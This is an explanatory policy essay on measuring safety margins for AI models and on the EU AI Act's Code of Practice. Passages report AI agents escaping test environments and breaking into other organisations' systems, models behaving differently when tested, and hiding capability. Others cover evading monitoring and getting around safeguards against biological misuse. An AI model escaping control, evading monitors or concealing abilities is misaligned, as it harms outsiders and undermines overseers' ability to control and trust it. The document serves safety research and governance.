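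An auditor also depends on what the company discloses. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and California suspended its driverless permits. The company later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The British act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about an automated vehicle or to give false information, and the company's managers can also be prosecuted.

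## Proposals to measure a safety margin for an AI model

The load on an AI model might be the number of requests it handles, the skill of the people attacking it, or the harm its abilities could do. Its strength might be how rarely it fails or how well its developer can contain it. Researchers and companies have proposed four kinds of measure: a maximum failure rate, a mathematical proof, a distance below a dangerous level of capability, and a limit on general capability.

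### A ceiling on the failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a failure limit that involves a political decision and a technical test. A public authority first chooses the highest tolerable probability of failure, δ, and the range of variation in the inputs, ε. Levy and Perl compare the choice of δ to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. The developer then checks the model against both values with a statistical tool called RoMA.

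RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random changes. It runs each copy through the network and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these confidences follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation can make them follow one, RoMA calculates the share of the curve above the failure threshold. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds an allowance for sampling error. The model passes only if the total is no higher than δ. An outside body could run the test without seeing the model's weights and repeat it after every update.

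Levy and Perl's example is an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They take δ from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, and divide it among glare, damage to the lens and electronic noise in the camera. Each failure probability *P* counts in proportion to how often the condition occurs, ω:

ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + ω₃*P*₃ ≤ δ

As an invented example, suppose that glare is present 2 percent of the time, a scratched lens 0.1 percent of the time and noise always. The system would just meet the limit if it failed once in 100 million hours under glare, once in 5 million hours with a scratched lens and six times in 10 billion hours from noise. The failure rate can therefore be much higher in a rare condition than in a common one.

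The example shows how the steps fit together, but Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for a braking system, and their method could not certify one in a billion in practice. The allowance for sampling error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. At 99 percent confidence, for *n* sampled images, it is:

√(ln(100) ÷ 2*n*)

With a million images, the allowance is 0.15 percent, so the lowest failure rate a regulator could certify is about one in 660. Certifying a rate of one in a billion would require 2.3 billion billion images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. The sample includes only images that the network classifies correctly before they are altered, so the regulator would have to count errors on unaltered images separately. Someone would also have to convert failures per image into failures per hour.

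Language models raise a further problem. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence scores often failed the test for a bell curve, which RoMA's formal guarantee requires. Its estimates were still close. In one comparison, it estimated that 94.44 percent of results were correct, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate near 5 percent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of variation until the bell curve returns, for example by swapping words for similar ones. A certificate based on those swaps would not cover the typing errors that people make in ordinary use.

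### Clean trials and attackers

A simpler test doesn't need the bell curve. Testers draw requests at random from the kind of use the legal rule covers and count the failures. The rule of thumb from aircraft software and test driving also works for trials instead of hours or miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required total rises to about 47,000. A developer can run 30,000 prompts in an afternoon, but grading the answers is harder. If the grader misses one failure in five, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of only one failure in 8,000.

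As with Gray Swan's attack rates, even a low failure rate makes at least one failure more likely as someone keeps trying. If the model fails on one in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent attempts is 63 percent.

| Failure rate per attempt | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% |
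| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1% |

Even the last row is optimistic, because attackers share what works, and a trick that has worked once may work nearly every time. RoMA treats failures as natural accidents, as aviation does, and makes no claim about malicious attacks. This approach is reasonable for a camera used for automatic braking, but it leaves out the main danger of a model that might help someone make a weapon.

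The attacker's effort may be a better measure of load. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A law could set a minimum number of expert hours and multiply it by a safety factor. But the result would depend on which experts did the work, and a newly published technique could reduce the hours needed for a model already in use.

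### Proof

A proof could cover every input within the stated conditions, including those an attacker would choose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes producing such a proof with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated level.

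Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a chemical tank that is 10 metres deep, and the specification requires the level to stay below 10 metres. In the world model, the liquid rises by at most one metre a minute, and the valve closes within a minute of a command. If the controller always orders the valve to close when the level reaches 8 metres, the level can't rise above 9 metres, which proves a safety margin of one metre.

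Proving something about a large neural network directly is much harder. Levy and Perl note that exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Benchmarks* that even checking whether a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Many individual cases are still solvable, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on verifying the whole network. An unverified model could propose a plan or write a short program, and the verifier would check only that output. A verified backup could also take over when needed, as in the aircraft designs with a conventional monitor.

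This kind of verification now takes much less work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians use. Models have improved a great deal since. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a £59 million programme, designed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach for uses such as running electricity grids.

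Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that better provers don't fix a wrong world model. He argues that nobody can describe the physical world, let alone human bodies and societies, completely enough for a proof to guarantee what happens there. If the valve on the tank jams, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. Similarly, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed under forces its designers hadn't considered, though their calculations held for the ones they had.

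*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a system that would keep many candidate world models, weight them by how well they fit the data, and reject an action if any sufficiently plausible candidate predicts harm. The system would no longer depend on a single description of the world, but a correct one must still be among the candidates. A legal duty to supply a proof therefore makes most sense for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe, such as tanks and electricity grids. For a chatbot, somebody would have to define "useful help with a chemical weapon" mathematically and predict what each reader would do with the text.

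### Distance below a dangerous capability

A model that can't help with a biological weapon doesn't need strong safeguards against doing so. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance. The safety margin is then the distance between what the model can do and the threshold.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a numerical safety margin in terms of "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to design the tests with a sixfold safety buffer. If a dangerous capability would appear at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning by 100. A model at 99 units might pass, but the next test would come at 396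 units, and the danger point would still be about 1.5 times that level.

The buffer depended on predicting how capabilities grow with effective compute, which no one could do reliably for a particular danger. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure when it revised the policy in October 2024. Under the new version, it would make a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further training, and judge whether the model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without measuring the model's distance from the threshold, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, relies on regular risk reports that set out the company's reasoning. The European Union's Code of Practice still requires a margin.

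All these arrangements depend on good tests of capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on such tests, warned in a call for proposals that the tests were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. One difficulty is that they usually measure what a model knows, while the risk depends on what a person can do with its help. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. The test did not measure how much such a model would help a beginner, though the result might suggest that it would help a great deal.

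Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to perform tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

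The result counts against reading a virology score as a measure of danger, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. Suppose a law allowed a model to at most double a novice's chance of success. The estimate of 1.4 is under that limit, but the range extends well above it, so the developer could not have shown that its model passed. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the share who complete all the core tasks. The experiment also ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. It included no trained biologists, who might gain more from the same help.

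### A limit on general capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on any particular danger. A language model learns to predict text before it learns to follow instructions, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To calculate the loss, the tester takes the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln(4), or about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, where this model would score 4. On both scales, lower values mean better prediction.

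Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would require safeguards before each increase in capability. In engineering terms, the model's capability would be the load and the developer's means of control the strength.

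OpenAI backed the proposal with data on the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

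A ceiling on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because that progress came from later stages of training, above all from teaching models to reason before they answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the two models had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already raised this problem for laws that rely on the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* likewise warns that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same computing power. Loss is still a better guide than computing power in one respect, because it also reflects more efficient pretraining methods.

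Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

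Kaplan's next concern is that a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but a switch to another training objective might have an innocent explanation. Companies want to look as good as possible on most benchmarks, but under a capability limit they would benefit from looking worse, so an auditor would have to search for abilities that the developer had hidden.

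The last drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

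Pachocki concedes several of these points. Larsen and colleagues report that the weaknesses he names include the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the lack of a link to tests that developers can act on. Laboratories divide text into fragments differently, which changes the score per fragment, but an outside body could probably fix this by preparing a shared dataset and measuring loss per character.

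Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could catch up quickly once it was relaxed or broken. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out the same risk in Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues also think further training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a limit because it would gain time and later agreements could extend it, but they want a third party to judge compliance.

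The case for using loss as one of several warning signs is persuasive, but loss alone would be a poor basis for a legal safety margin. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model with a loss of 0.70 is than one with a loss of 0.76, or how good monitoring would have to be to make up for the difference.

### Do test results carry over to real use?

Stanovsky and colleagues object in general to rules that depend on testing, because no theory predicts how AI models will behave in untested cases. They argue that a crash test is informative because force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its occupants at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds. Without an equivalent law for deep learning, a benchmark of any size may give no information about how a model will handle the next request.

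They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy. By chance, every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that refuses any sentence containing "help" would get full marks, but would still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word. Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some image classifiers labelled every sports picture as tennis.

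The best reply is that random sampling works without a theory of the mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. If the regulator drew its test at random from what children really ask, dangerous requests without the word "help" would appear about as often as they do in use, and a toy that relied on the shortcut would fail on them. The calculation behind the 30,000 clean trials is valid whatever happens inside the network. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that developers repeatedly adjust their models until they pass, which fits the models to the quirks of the benchmark. This is a serious problem for a published or reused test, but a regulator could avoid most of it by drawing a fresh sample for each model and using it once.

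Physics is also less useful in crash testing than the equation suggests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front hits the barrier. The first 11 models tested were all from luxury or near-luxury brands, and such cars usually did well in the older frontal test, but only three were rated "good" or "acceptable". Engineers knew that slower crashes are milder, but they could not predict from this what would happen when a car hit the barrier at a different point.

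Sampling still can't cover attackers or uses that begin after the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, so even a well-drawn sample can give misleading results. Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore right about hostile and unfamiliar use, but their claim is too strong when applied to the average failure rate in stable, ordinary use.

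Some researchers do find regular patterns in benchmark results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* relates the computing power used in pretraining to the best benchmark scores models can reach, and checks the relationship by fitting it to earlier generations of models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past data to test six ways of predicting AI agents' scores. Regulators could use such forecasts to tell when a capability threshold is near. But these methods predict scores, and the laboratory trial with novices shows how much a score can differ from a real outcome.

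Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to approve every decision an AI system makes in high-risk uses and would put warning labels on systems with other uses. One of them, Gadi Perl, later co-wrote the proposal for statistical certificates. According to that proposal, human approval has a weakness because people who oversee fast automated systems can check only a fraction of the decisions and tend to trust the machine.

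### Safety cases for AI

Since each measure leaves something out, a developer might combine several of them in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a model can't give a novice significant help with a cyberattack. The evidence might be the model's results on a set of hacking tasks. In the argument, the developer has to explain why failure on those tasks means that the model would also fail to help in a real attack, the connection that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing.

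Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power start from a precise specification and a list of known hazards. Engineers break the main claim into smaller claims about components and check each one. Lee and colleagues explain that this method is hard to apply to AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and some only after people have begun to use it. Developers also often have no correct answer to score the model against, and the baseline they use instead may never have passed a safety assessment. A hospital or government office that builds a service on another company's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model without notice.

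Lee and colleagues want the safety case to be updated as the AI system changes. Software would link each claim in it to current test and monitoring results, and a government body or accredited third party would check it. A registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace what had changed. Their example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a much narrower task than those of a frontier model.

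A regulator could require numbers in such a case, such as a maximum failure rate in ordinary use and a minimum number of expert hours to defeat the safeguards. It could also require the developer to state in advance which results would lead it to withdraw a claim. If a new version of the model passed a hacking test that the old one had failed, the developer could no longer claim that the model can't help a novice, and would have to show instead that its safeguards were strong enough.

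## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires safety tests for two groups of AI products. The first, high-risk systems, includes software for sensitive decisions such as hiring and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The second, general-purpose models with systemic risk, covers the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For these models, a code of practice from July 2025 also calls for a safety margin. The Act and the Code describe in detail what developers must assess and document, but let them set almost every threshold.

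### Tests for high-risk systems

Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, information or training for the rest. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, so in practice the developer decides first and a regulator may disagree later.

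The developer also has to test the system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For example, a company that makes software for screening job applications might decide before testing that the software may wrongly reject at most 3 percent of qualified applicants. If the test finds 4 percent, the company can't raise the limit to 5 percent and declare a pass. But a competitor could set its limit at 10 percent from the start and sell a worse product, as long as it could defend that limit as appropriate. In Coglianese and Lazer's classification, Article 9 is a management rule under which each company writes its own performance rule.

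Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives buyers and regulators a specific claim to check. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backups and fail-safe plans are optional ways to achieve this, whereas US aircraft rules forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Where appropriate, developers must also protect their systems against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

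Vague words such as "appropriate" are common in safety law. The EU planned to use technical standards to specify what Articles 9 and 15 require, just as an FAA circular puts a number on "extremely improbable".

### Harmonised standards and the postponement

EU product laws usually set broad safety requirements and leave the measurements to harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks European standards bodies to write these standards and publishes references to the ones it accepts. Authorities then presume that a product that meets a standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EU toy law, for example, protects children under three from small parts that could choke them. The standard specifies a test cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and a toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside.

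A standard for the AI Act could specify how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, including what data to use and how many cases to test. It would probably not set one maximum error rate for all high-risk systems, because the same articles apply to exam scoring, credit checks and border control. To set maximum rates, the standards bodies would have to write a separate standard for each use.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards by April 2025. The Act was not final until mid-2024, so the committees spent the first year working from a text that was still changing. They also need consensus among national delegations, which is slow to reach. Existing international standards were only partly useful, because they mostly deal with risks to an organisation's own goals, while the Act is about harm to other people.

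The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators justified the delay by citing the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, four days before the first high-risk deadline.

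| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The reasoning resembles that of the *Chrysler* judges, who delayed the passive-restraint rule until NHTSA had specified a proper test dummy. Both delays leave people without the protection in the meantime. Even after the new dates, a company can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the rules if it sold the first unit before they applied, until it significantly changes the design.

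The amendments also narrowed the high-risk category. AI in a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if the developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI that merely assists users or improves performance. Legislators moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, but the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may exempt products from individual AI Act requirements if the products' own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

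The amendments add a ban that comes closer to a performance rule than anything in Article 9. Companies may not sell an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards reliably prevent this. The ban sets no maximum failure rate, but it describes specific outputs that a regulator can try to produce.

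### What Article 55 requires

The duties for general-purpose models apply to any model that the Act classes as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The law requires a stress test but doesn't set a pass mark. If a red team breaks a model's safeguards in half its attempts, the developer has still done the required testing. The developer must then reduce the risk, but Article 55 doesn't say by how much.

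### One model under the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to turn these duties into a procedure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks of each model, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

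The Code requires the developers it covers to examine four risks before releasing a model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each of the four, they must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.

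For cyberattacks, the developer builds a test of 200 simulated break-ins to company networks. It starts its next risk tier at a 50 percent success rate because it judges that a model this capable could let an ordinary criminal shut down a hospital.

The developer must then apply a safety margin, which has to be "appropriate" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk itself may grow, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
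- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because attackers find ways around them.

Suppose the developer expects better tools to raise Model M's score by 8 percentage points within a few months, and outside testers have tended to get scores about 7 points higher than the developer's own staff. The developer adds the two figures to set a margin of 15 points, so it will treat the tier as reached at 35 percent. Model M succeeds in 62 of the 200 break-ins, or 31 percent, so the developer judges the risk acceptable without extra safeguards.

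The AI Office could question that decision. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the break-ins that matter, a score of 31 percent has a sampling error of about 6 points either way at 95 percent confidence, so the true figure could be 37 percent, above the developer's limit. The Code requires the margin to cover uncertainty in the assessment, so the Office could reasonably ask for a wider margin or a longer test.

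Some months later, the developer gives Model M new tools and its score rises to 40 percent. The developer now has to add the safeguards its framework describes for the next tier and finish a new assessment before it releases the change. It decides that at most one in 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack may succeed. Because attackers adapt, it requires a rate of at most one in 2,000 in its own tests, a factor of safety of 2. If the safeguards fail more often than that in the tests, the Code forbids the developer to go ahead until it has improved them and repeated the assessment.

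| Step | What the Code requires | What the developer of Model M chose |
|---|---|---|
| Test | State-of-the-art methods that suit the risk | 200 simulated break-ins |
| Risk tier | Measurable, based on capabilities | 50 percent success |
| Safety margin | "Appropriate" to the risk and its uncertainties | 15 percentage points |
| Safeguards | Sufficiently robust against attack | At most 1 success in 1,000 attempts |
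| Margin for safeguards | The same general duty as above | A factor of 2 |

Every number in the last column comes from the developer. A competitor that started its tier at 40 percent and used the same 15-point margin would have had a limit of 25 percent, so it would have needed extra safeguards for the original Model M. The margin doesn't have to be a number, since the Code also allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and placeholders for companies to fill in.

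The developer must still use methods at least as good as the state of the art and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a company may revise its framework at any time if it records what it changed and why. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024, when it dropped its sixfold buffer.

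### Outside testers and reports

A developer must normally have independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version helps them distinguish a model that can't do something dangerous from one that merely refuses. The developer may not punish evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

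A developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can file a shorter report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The full report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report therefore resembles a safety case, but the Code doesn't require prior approval, so a developer can release a model on the day it files its report.

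The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

### Signing and not signing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every developer of a model with systemic risk has to comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the 2026 amendments confirm that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, create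 no presumption of conformity.

Euronews reported that the Code of Practice had 26 initial signatories (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so the Code is the usual starting point even for companies that reject it. Meta could, for example, use a different method to decide whether a model's cyber risk is acceptable, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the method satisfies Article 55.

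### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, governs how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help.

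These powers let the Commission run its own stress test on a model that is already on sale, as NHTSA does with cars. But NHTSA can compare a roof's strength with a fixed multiple of the car's weight. If Commission staff broke a model's safeguards in 2 percent of attempts, they would still have to argue that 2 percent was too high.

They would also need enough experts to make that argument. A few months before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety. In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which attracts specialists with higher pay and faster hiring.

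The first major case concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

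On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Both companies had disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so they might also dispute whether it can penalise them for what happened before that date.

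### Does the Act cover tests of unreleased models?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

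Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans take the opposing view and think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The provisions can be reconciled if the duties begin when a model goes on the market but then cover its whole development, including earlier tests. On this reading, the Commission would have a good case if the models in the incidents were on sale at the time or went on sale later, but a poor one if the companies never released them.

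A company that uses an ordinary model only for its own internal work can sometimes avoid the Act's duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exception doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. A developer that uses an unreleased frontier model to write the company's software might therefore be covered. It is less clear that testing a model for safety counts as using it.

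The research exemption also has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the exception probably doesn't apply to an agent that accidentally escapes onto the internet and attacks another company, even though the attack takes place in the real world. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

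The exemption makes sense for most research, since a university shouldn't need a risk report for every experiment, but it is poorly suited to tests that could harm outsiders. An aircraft manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype long before the design has a type certificate, because a prototype can crash on people who have nothing to do with the test.

### Objections to the Code

Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, since a company can follow the Code and still face an investigation. The complaint about overreach is weaker, because Article 55 already requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it's hard to see how they could do so without deciding which risks are acceptable. The Code also leaves room for better or cheaper methods that achieve equal results. xAI called other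 parts of the Code "overreach" but still signed the safety chapter, which suggests that at least one critic could accept that chapter's demands.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's timetable because the rules were unclear and the standards were missing. Legislators later allowed 16 extra months for high-risk uses such as hiring, but none for general-purpose models. That difference is defensible because developers of general-purpose models had the Code to work from, while makers of hiring software had no finished standard.

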